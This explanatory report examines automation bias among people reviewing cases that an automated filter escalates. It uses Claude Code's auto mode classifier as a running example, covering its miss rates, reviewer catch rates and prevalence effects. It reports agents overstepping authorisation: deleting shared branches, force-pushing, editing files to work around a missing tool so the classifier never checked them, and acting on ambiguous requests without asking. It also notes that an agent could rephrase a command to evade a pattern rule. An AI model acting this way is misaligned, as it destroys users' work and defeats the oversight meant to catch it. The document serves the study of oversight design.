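# Automation bias in human review of escalated cases

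## What an escalation queue is and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of output, rather than on other available evidence. Psychologists studying pilots named it in the 1990s. It now matters to any organisation that lets software settle routine cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. The software acts as a filter, and sending a case to the person is called escalation (or deferral, in machine-learning papers). The cases waiting for review make up the escalation queue, and the person's approval serves as the safeguard.

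In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from an internal incident log, a user told the coding agent Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A coding agent writes code and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the programmer's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's filter should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

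In that design, the agent looks for a safer route when an action is blocked, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. By August 2026 the agent could also ask the user directly for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For example, a programmer halfway through another task might see a request to delete a set of branches and have to approve or reject it.

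### Where an error can pass

The arrangement consists of the filter, the queue, the reviewer and whatever check comes later. A bad case can get through at any of them.

The filter may settle a case as routine, so that no reviewer sees it. When Anthropic ran its filter on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter let 17% through. The queue can also fail less visibly, by delivering a case without the facts needed to decide it. If a prompt shows the deletion pattern but not the branches it matches, the programmer has little to examine. The reviewer may then approve a case that should have been rejected. A later check, such as a colleague's review, an audit or an appeal, helps only if someone can still undo the harm. Anthropic's filter lets the agent edit files inside the project without examination because programmers can review those edits afterwards through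 version control. The company treats the deletion of shared branches as irreversible, so the programmer's approval is effectively the last check on that command.

A filter or a reviewer can also make the opposite error and stop a good action, which causes delay and annoyance.

Only some escalated cases are ambiguous, meaning that competent reviewers with the same information would disagree about them. The branch deletion is doubtful at the filter because the user's words do not settle what he meant, but he knows what he meant, so the case is easy for him if he reads the list. Other escalated cases are hard for any reviewer, and a missed error means something different in those cases because there may be no agreed answer.

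### From vigilance to automation bias

Research on people who supervise machines is much older than coding agents. In 1950 Mackworth published studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such work, in *Ironies of Automation*, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The finding does not transfer directly to an escalation queue, because the reviewer has something to do with every case, even though bad cases may be rare.

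Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties with little support for any of them. An escalation queue creates such a collection on purpose. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, asking a human to decide which of its decisions to accept is an impossible task, because the human has no clear standard for judging them. Her remark about logs is also relevant to approval buttons. Managers made operators keep a log so that they would stay attentive, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

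The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka shifted attention from people who get bored watching a system to people who receive advice from one. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues defined the term by the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The two kinds are commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong automated recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

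*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a commission error in a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Since a quarter of pilots made the mistake without automation, the automated checklist cannot account for the whole 75%.

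The cleanest early test of omission errors is one that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives accuracy with the aid as 65% on these events, but the mean implies about 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, with only one student following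 none.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it. In this experiment, automation bias occurred alongside a net gain in accuracy. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much worse the newly missed events are than the ones it helped people catch, which a count of correct responses does not measure.

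The two errors also seem to respond to different remedies. In a second experiment, Skitka explained both errors to some participants beforehand. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but omission errors did not change. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either type of error.

Definitions of automation bias vary. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie it to incorrect advice and treat missing advice separately. This report uses the broader sense, which covers both. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a single model based on attention. They found complacency, meaning slack monitoring of a system the operator assumes is working,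 where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer who does nothing but review may still be prone to automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in single tasks as well, such as looking for cancer in medical images.

### Other reasons for a wrong approval

Suppose the programmer approves the deletion and a colleague's work disappears. The approval could have had several causes, only some of which are automation bias.

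The escalation is itself an automated output, and a programmer who took it at face value would be suspicious of the command. A hasty approval therefore counts as automation bias only if the programmer relied on another automated output, such as a reassuring description beside the command or the absence of any warning about the branch that mattered. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. A programmer who never opens the list of branches shows the weak form, while one who sees a colleague's branch on the list and trusts the agent's description over it shows the strong form. Putting the list in plain view would help the first programmer but might do nothing for the second.

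Fatigue could also explain a reviewer's mistakes, since tired people make more of them with or without an automated adviser. Researchers can separate fatigue from automation bias by giving people the same events under both conditions, as Skitka did. Fatigue alone would not explain why one group missed more than ten times as many of the six events as the other. In a working queue, the two are harder to separate because a tired reviewer has more reason to rely on the automated advice.

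Reliance on a good system can be rational. Suppose a reviewer judges a certain type of case correctly 90% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time. If she has no special evidence about the case in front of her, following the system is the better policy, even though one time in twenty it will lead to what looks like a commission error. Definitions that refer to over-reliance, such as the one Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use for policymakers in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, presuppose some standard of how much reliance is right. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished overreliance, which they called misuse, from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. Reliance becomes bias when the person passes over contrary evidence that was available with reasonable effort.

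The results from Skitka's students are fairly strong evidence of bias by this test. The accurate gauges were on the same screen as the aid. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Relying on it gave them no clear advantage elsewhere, since their joystick tracking was not significantly better than that of the students who worked unaided.

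Finally, the reviewer may have had no real opportunity to refuse. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors as automation bias if they come from an unreasonable workload, or if the person had no time to verify the output or to act on what they found. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts approved targets proposed by a system called Lavender after a few seconds' scrutiny. To the extent that the analysts lacked time to check, they attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system. The same reasoning should cover a reviewer who sees the problem but lacks the authority to reject the case, since training her to be more sceptical would not help.

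### Telling good cases from bad

Signal detection theory provides terms for measuring how well a reviewer performs. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Bad cases look more suspicious on average, but some harmless deletions look more suspicious than some disastrous ones. The reviewer rejects any case that looks suspicious enough.

In ordinary talk, calling a reviewer "careful" mixes two things. One is the ability to tell good cases from bad, which depends on skill, attention and the information in view. The other is the decision threshold, which is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting a case. Both affect the catch rate, which is the share of bad cases the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases the reviewer rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a reviewer can catch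 more bad cases just by becoming more suspicious of every case. To catch more without extra false alarms, the reviewer has to get better at telling the cases apart.

The same terms describe filters. Anthropic's filter has a fast first stage, told to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders only the actions the first has flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Part of this change is the effect of a higher threshold, because the second stage can only release flagged actions and so can never raise the catch rate. But it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged and only about 11% of the dangerous ones, so it was also distinguishing between the two. These percentages are rough, since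 the harmless actions came from 10,000 real commands and the dangerous ones from a separate set of just 52.

### Approval rate and catch rate

The approval rate, the share of all reviewed cases that the reviewer approves, is the easiest number for organisations to collect, but it is not very informative by itself. For example, four reviewers might each work through the same queue of 1,000 cases, of which 20 are bad (a prevalence of 2%).

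| Reviewer | Bad cases rejected (of 20) | Good cases rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Examines each case, with some errors | 18 | 12 | 97% | 90% |
| Rejects 30 cases without looking | 1 | 29 | 97% | 5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, and the one who makes no errors approves more than either of them.

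Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are bad. The share of cases rejected equals the prevalence times the catch rate, plus the share of good cases times the false-alarm rate. The catch rate therefore cannot exceed the share rejected divided by the prevalence. A reviewer who rejects 3% of cases might be catching every bad one if 2% are bad, but at most 30% of them if 10% are bad, and at most 6% if half are bad. So a 97% approval rate could be appropriate for routine cases, but it would be strong evidence of poor review in a queue that a good filter had filled with bad cases.

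Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, of which users approve 97%, are closer to the routine stream than to an escalation queue. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so to measure the catch rate, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them rejected it. This test at least measured the right quantity, although the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product.

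Even a low catch rate does not prove rubber-stamping, which is approving a case without an examination that could have led to rejection. Some of those testers may have read the command and misjudged it. A reviewer who approves a good case unread has also rubber-stamped it, but no harm follows that would reveal this. An organisation can tell whether reviewers examine cases only from what they do before they decide, such as how long they spend and whether they open the list of branches. To measure missed errors, it needs cases with a known right answer, which it can plant in the queue as seeded cases without telling the reviewer. Seeded cases are clear by design, so a reviewer who catches all of them may still be doing little more than guessing on ambiguous cases.

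## How an automatic filter decides which cases reach a person

Engineers have two main ways to decide which cases a filter should leave to a person. Under selective prediction, a model settles a case only when it is confident enough. Under learning to defer, the system also estimates how well the person would do on the same case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the second approach to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer.

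### A score, a threshold and two costs

Selective prediction needs a score for each case and a threshold. Turan (2026) built such a filter for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest for risk on a scale from 0 to 100. Actions that score below the threshold run, and the rest wait for a person.

The right threshold depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked, and a penalty of 1 to asking a person about an action, whether it is harmless or should be blocked. Suppose the filter estimates a probability *p* that an action should be blocked and 1 − *p* that it is harmless. The average penalty is 50*p* for letting it run and 1 for asking, so the filter should ask whenever *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. If the penalty for a miss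 were 5 instead of 50, the threshold would be 20%.

A filter that follows this rule will send a person many actions that it scores as 95% likely to be harmless. Escalation by such a filter means only that the risk is worth checking, not that the action is probably bad.

The calculation works only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 2% of the actions scored at 2% are bad. Turan does not claim this for the filter's scores, and instead tried a series of thresholds on 125 agent actions and calculated the average cost of each. The policy with the lowest average cost was to escalate almost everything, because the filter could not avoid every miss without also flagging nearly all the safe actions. The test made that result likely, because Turan had deliberately chosen hard cases and labelled two-thirds of them as needing either approval or a block. On Turan's cost scale, asking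 about all 125 actions would cost 73 and letting them all run would cost 1,810.

### Comparing the filter with the person

Learning to defer compares the probability that the model's best answer is right with the probability that the person's answer is right, and sends the case to the person if the second is at least as high as the first. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 60% chance, the model keeps the case, because escalating it would make a correct answer less likely. If the figures are 95% and 98%, the case goes to the person, who may have information the model lacks, such as which branches a colleague still uses.

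Mou and colleagues set out the standard version of the mathematics. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer to case *x*, *m* the person's answer and *y* the correct one. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Training aims to minimise the average value of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · [*m* ≠ *y*]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Only the error of whoever decides the case counts. To learn the rule, the system needs past cases that come with both the person's answer and the correct one.

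This formula treats all errors as equally bad. With Turan's costs, the threshold also depends on the reviewer's catch rate, *c*. Asking still costs 1, but it prevents the loss of 50 only if the reviewer rejects the bad action, so asking is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/(50*c*). The threshold is 2% for a perfect reviewer, 4% for one who catches half the bad actions and 20% for one who catches a tenth. The worse the reviewer, the fewer cases the filter should escalate. Risky actions that are no longer escalated need some other treatment, such as an automatic block.

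Most systems of this kind treat a person's accuracy on a given type of case as fixed. But in a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A filter that relied on the early figure would underestimate false alarms later in the morning. Some newer designs, including Mou and colleagues' own, adjust deferral as the reviewer's performance changes. Besides fatigue, the filter itself can affect accuracy by changing the mix of cases the person sees, so a figure measured on unfiltered cases may not hold for the filtered ones.

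### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a filter replaces ordinary permission prompts. The mode resembles selective prediction combined with a set of written rules. According to Anthropic, the filter checks an action against those rules and the user's instructions, without comparing its own accuracy with the user's.

Actions on a built-in allow-list, such as reading or searching files, run without a check because they cannot change anything. Commands that the user's own narrow rules permit and edits to files inside the project also run without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. These include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

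The first of the classifier's two stages gives a yes or no without reasoning, and the second reasons step by step. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the output of the agent's tools because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

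The two stages together block fewer harmless actions than the first stage alone, but they miss more dangerous ones. Of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation, the first stage alone missed 1.8% and the two together missed 5.7%.

The 17% miss rate on real actions is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had discovered the problem later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

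Auto mode pauses and asks the user to review an action after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. It resumes if the user approves the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. If so, many of the actions that reach the user this way are false alarms, even though each follows a series of blocks.

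Some cases reach a person without a score. A user can write a rule that forces a prompt for any command beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server. But the rule matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that the agent can write the same push in a way that doesn't trigger it. In unattended runs with no one set up to answer prompts, a blocked action does not run and the agent continues working.

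### What two filters would send to a reviewer

To see how the second stage changes a queue, suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and every flagged action goes to a person. The number of dangerous actions is an assumption, and in the real product most blocked actions go back to the agent. By Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. With both stages, those rates are 0.4% and 17%.

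| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged (of 9,980) | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions flagged (of 20) | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Cases in the queue | 867 | 57 |
| Prevalence in the queue | 2% | 29% |
| Dangerous actions no reviewer sees | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The second stage removes about 810 cases from the reviewer's queue, but about two additional dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. With the second stage, a reviewer who made no errors would approve 71% of the queue instead of 98%.

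The 29% depends heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions. With two in 10,000 instead of 20, only 4% of the shorter queue would be dangerous, and with 100 it would be 68%. To decide how suspicious its reviewers should be, an organisation therefore needs to know how common bad cases are before filtering, as well as its filter's error rates.

### The end-to-end miss rate

A dangerous action gets through if the filter misses it, or if the filter flags it and the reviewer approves it anyway. Let *m* be the filter's miss rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate on the dangerous actions that the filter flags. Then

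end-to-end miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)

If the reviewer caught 90% of the dangerous actions in the queue, the end-to-end miss rate would be about 16% with the first stage alone and about 25% with both stages. The first stage alone looks safer only because the calculation assumes that the reviewer examines its queue of 867 cases as well as she would examine 57.

To catch as many dangerous actions with the shorter queue as with the longer one, a reviewer needs a catch rate about 1.125 times as high. A reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous actions in the longer queue would need to catch 90% in the shorter one, and a reviewer who catches 50% would need to catch 56%. If she catches more than about 89% in the longer queue, even perfect review of the shorter one can't make up for the dangerous actions that the second stage lets through. The case for a stricter filter therefore depends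 on how much better people do when they have less to review, which can't be determined from the filter's own statistics.

When review is poor, the choice of filter makes little difference. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the figure for Anthropic's paid testers, the end-to-end miss rates for the two filters would be 87% and 89%. Those testers were answering ordinary prompts, so people reviewing a filtered queue may behave differently.

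### Errors that never reach the queue

The end-to-end miss rate can never fall below *m*, the share of bad cases that the filter doesn't escalate, however good the reviewer is. The filter escalates only cases with high enough scores, so a bad case with a low score goes ahead without review. Lowering the threshold slightly adds only the cases just below it. The organisation would have to escalate nearly everything to include a bad case that the filter scores as almost certainly safe.

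Many of auto mode's misses appear to be confident errors of this kind. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its configuration guide requires specific wording, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not.

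A filter can also be wrong with high confidence because it lacks a fact. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and a filter that reads only the text cannot determine which will happen. The written rules can also cause such errors. Willison (2026) observed in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the default rules let an agent install any software package on the project's own list. If an attacker has tampered with a new release of a listed package, and the list does not fix the version, the installation can pass as routine. Willison would rather confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed limits on the files and networks it can reach.

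An independent test shows how much the miss rate can vary with the type of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that had a clear purpose but left the target, extent or risk unspecified. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised. Ninety-three of the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. In cleanup tasks, for instance, agents that could not find the expected command-line tool edited the underlying files instead, which had much the same effect. Among the other 160 actions, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

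Ji and colleagues designed this as a stress test and do not think the 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. The test is still a reason not to assume that a filter will have the same miss rate on different kinds of work. It also shows that a bad case can bypass both the classifier and the reviewer if the designers decided in advance that its whole category was safe.

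### When the filter is unsure and when people disagree

A case that scores near the threshold is hard for the filter to classify, but it may be easy for a person. The branch deletion, for example, is easy to judge for the user who asked for it. A filter may also give a score far from the threshold to an action that experienced programmers would disagree about, such as installing an unfamiliar package.

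Engineers often use "ambiguous" for a request that fits more than one action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the word this way in its test of 11 language models on office tasks, which included a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two of her messages had that subject. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of such tasks they changed something without asking. If a model does not detect its own uncertainty, it will not escalate the case.

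For cases like the two emails, it matters who receives the question. The user can answer it immediately, but a colleague reviewing the agent's work would know no more than the model about which email the user meant, so her approval would add no information.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a user's intent. A system can check afterwards whether an action followed the rules, but the intent was in the user's mind, so there is nothing to check an estimate of it against. The paper recommends showing users an estimate with a confidence level instead of calling an action "verified". The argument is persuasive for filters and for reviewers other than the user. It is weaker when users review their own cases, because they can at least say what they wanted, although a programmer who asked for a cleanup may never have thought about the branches on the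 server.

The evidence for ambiguity in the stricter sense is how often reviewers with the same information disagree. Turan had three raters sort the same 125 agent actions into safe, needing approval and blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which Turan describes as moderate. A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. One rater, described as pragmatic, called 87 actions safe, while a cautious one called only 45 safe. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much risk to accept, and two such reviewers could read a case the same way and still decide it differently.

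But Turan's three raters were a language model playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with strict compliance. Telling the model to adopt different attitudes would produce some disagreement whatever the actions were, and 54 of the actions came from a group that Turan had chosen for being unclear. The 0.52 is therefore not an estimate of how often human reviewers would disagree in a working queue, and they could agree more or less than the model did.

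Real disagreement would also cause a problem for the deferral rule, because comparing the model's chance of being right with the person's requires a correct answer. Turan used one author's labels as the correct answers to calculate the filter's errors, but the majority of the simulated raters matched those labels only 74% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, whether the filter made an error depends on whose judgement the organisation adopts.

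## How removing routine cases changes reviewers' thresholds and skills

A reviewer's verdict on a case depends partly on the cases that came before it. She has good reason to approve a doubtful case if nearly every escalation so far has been harmless, and to reject it if a third have been dangerous. The filter changes the share of dangerous cases in her queue by removing routine ones, which may also affect how well she can tell good cases from bad.

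### The best threshold for a given queue

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reviewer's impression of a case suggests that the case is bad. It is the probability that a bad case gives that impression divided by the probability that a good case does. A ratio of 5 means that bad cases give the impression five times as often as good cases do, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence is neutral.

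If a share *p* of the queue is bad, the odds that a case is bad are *p*/(1 − *p*) before she looks at it. By Bayes' rule, the odds after she looks are that figure multiplied by the likelihood ratio. She should reject the case if approving it has the higher expected cost, which happens when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong approval]

The first bracket is the odds that a case in the queue is good. Those odds are 49 to 1 in the earlier queue where 2% of cases were bad, and about 2.4 to 1 in the one where 29% were.

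Suppose the two errors are equally serious and a request to delete some branches has a likelihood ratio of 5. In the first queue, the chance that the request is bad rises from 2% to 9% when the reviewer examines it, so she should approve it. In the second, it rises from 29% to 67%, so she should reject it. She should reject a command with a ratio of 1,000 in either queue. Prevalence therefore matters most when the evidence is ambiguous.

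A reviewer seldom knows how common harmful requests are and must estimate it from experience. After several hundred harmless escalations, she will approve an ambiguous deletion request even if she reads it carefully. She would have rejected the request if the evidence against it had been stronger, so she is not rubber-stamping. Her approval need not involve automation bias either, since she may have relied only on her own past cases.

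The same reasoning predicts catch rates. Suppose that suspicion varies from case to case in a bell curve, and that bad cases look two standard deviations more suspicious than good ones on average. A reviewer with this ability, shown one good case and one bad one, would pick out the bad one 92% of the time. Her best threshold in each queue would give these results:

| Cost of a wrong approval | Share of queue that is bad | Likelihood ratio needed to reject | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
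|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong rejection | 2% | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Same as a wrong rejection | 29% | 2.4 | 71% | 7% |
| Five times a wrong rejection | 2% | 9.8 | 44% | 2% |
| Five times a wrong rejection | 29% | 0.5 | 91% | 26% |

If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, a reviewer of unchanged ability and diligence catches 17% of bad cases in one queue and 71% in the other. A low catch rate can therefore result from a sensible policy, depending on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong approval were 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the ratio of penalties that Turan used for the filter, the reviewer of the 2% queue should reject anything that looks even slightly more like a bad case than a good one. A reviewer who approves doubtful deletions in that queue may have estimated the prevalence correctly but still give too little weight to the harm.

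### What happens when targets are rare

Psychologists have tested the effect of prevalence mainly with visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Their 2005 paper made this "low-prevalence effect" widely known.

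*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials had a target with one in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's decision thresholds moved towards answering "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other objects changed by 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. The formula predicts this pattern. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

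Expertise does not seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists or airport security officers. Evans and colleagues, cited in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, reported that radiologists may miss rare lesions more often than common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates at work as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but without a comparison in which the same people looked for common targets, we cannot tell how much of the problem is due to rarity.

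People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage screening, describes people looking at fewer objects in each image and answering "absent" sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert account for this with a model that has two thresholds, the ordinary decision threshold and one that sets how long a person searches before giving up. In the branch example, a programmer whose decision threshold had shifted would read the whole list and approve a doubtful deletion, while one whose search threshold had shifted would approve it before she reached the branch that mattered. Stopping the search early is much closer to rubber-stamping, and an organisation could detect it from the time she spent on the case.

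Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. A distracted person who answers "absent" by habit will make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, much like someone who has raised her threshold, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the answers alone.

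Wolfe and colleagues also tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. False alarms rose too, which suggests that the bursts lowered people's thresholds without sharpening their judgement. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward also diminishes the effect, as one would expect if people weigh the consequences of their answers as well as prevalence.

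### When rarity makes people stricter

Other experiments have found the opposite. Levari and colleagues asked people to classify items from a continuous range, such as dots shading from purple to blue, one at a time. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue. They also began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless research proposals as unethical when unethical proposals became rare. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer affected in this way would start to reject cases she used to approve.

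Feedback seems to determine which effect appears. Lyu and colleagues found that people widened the category when they weren't told whether their answers were right, and narrowed it when they got feedback after each item. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both novices and experts distinguishing cancerous blood cells from normal ones became more reluctant to report cancer at low prevalence if they received feedback, but showed no significant shift without it. Song and Wolfe found a similar result with road hazards. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every trial increased the usual shift by about one standard deviation.

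Caruso and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that no target was present, which strengthens the expectation that the next trial won't have one either. People who receive no feedback may instead take their long run of "absent" answers as a sign that they are missing targets.

Reviewers of escalated cases usually get clearer feedback about wrong rejections than about wrong approvals. A programmer who wrongly rejects a command sees at once that the agent has stalled. If she wrongly approves the deletion of a colleague's branch, weeks may pass before anyone notices, and the loss may never be traced to her. She will therefore underestimate how many bad cases the queue contains, and her threshold for rejecting them will be too high even by her own standards. Experiments that distorted feedback in the opposite direction make this plausible.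 When Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed some targets, the participants became more willing to report one. In a mammography task, Kunar and colleagues reversed the low-prevalence effect with feedback that exaggerated people's misses.

### Whether a better filter makes reviewers stricter

A filter that removes many harmless cases raises the prevalence in the queue, so by the formula it should lower the reviewer's threshold. Medical screening has long worked similarly. In a breast screening programme, cancer may be present in 0.5% of images but in a much larger share of those referred after a suspicious first reading, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of decisions about images of skin lesions. If reviewers respond to prevalence as people do in visual search, a good filter should improve their catch rate.

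Some of the evidence supports this prediction. In the pooled studies, the threshold moved about 0.05 standard deviations further for each percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. The effect of Wolfe's bursts of common targets also lasted into later trials in which targets were rare. But most of the low-prevalence conditions in these studies were between 2% and 5%, and the comparison conditions were near 50%, so there is little data for a queue that is 29% bad.

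The experiments without feedback are less encouraging. If people don't change their thresholds at low prevalence unless someone tells them how they are doing, a filter could greatly increase the share of dangerous cases in the queue without making reviewers any stricter. Concept change might even make them more lenient. If rare bad cases widen a reviewer's idea of what is bad, frequent flagrant ones could narrow it, making a moderately risky command look acceptable by comparison. Announcing the prevalence may not solve the problem. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their searches differently from those they get from instructions.

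The prediction itself also has a problem. In the experiments, the researchers changed how often targets appeared but left the remaining images as hard as before, whereas a filter removes the good cases that look least suspicious. Suppose the filter escalates every command that deletes something on a shared server, and the reviewer can see this feature too. Prevalence is higher in her queue because every case has the feature, but for the same reason the feature no longer helps her tell good cases from bad. The lower likelihood ratio exactly offsets the higher prevalence. If she can see everything the filter used, her verdict on a given command should be the same however much of the stream the filter has removed.

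So a reviewer should be stricter after filtering only to the extent that an escalation gives her information she cannot see for herself. If she becomes stricter just because more of her cases are bad, she counts the same evidence twice and will reject too many good cases. For the same reason, the table above is too favourable to the 29% queue. It assumes that good and bad cases are equally easy to tell apart in both queues, but the harmless commands that remain after strict filtering tend to resemble dangerous ones.

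### What reviewers lose with the routine cases

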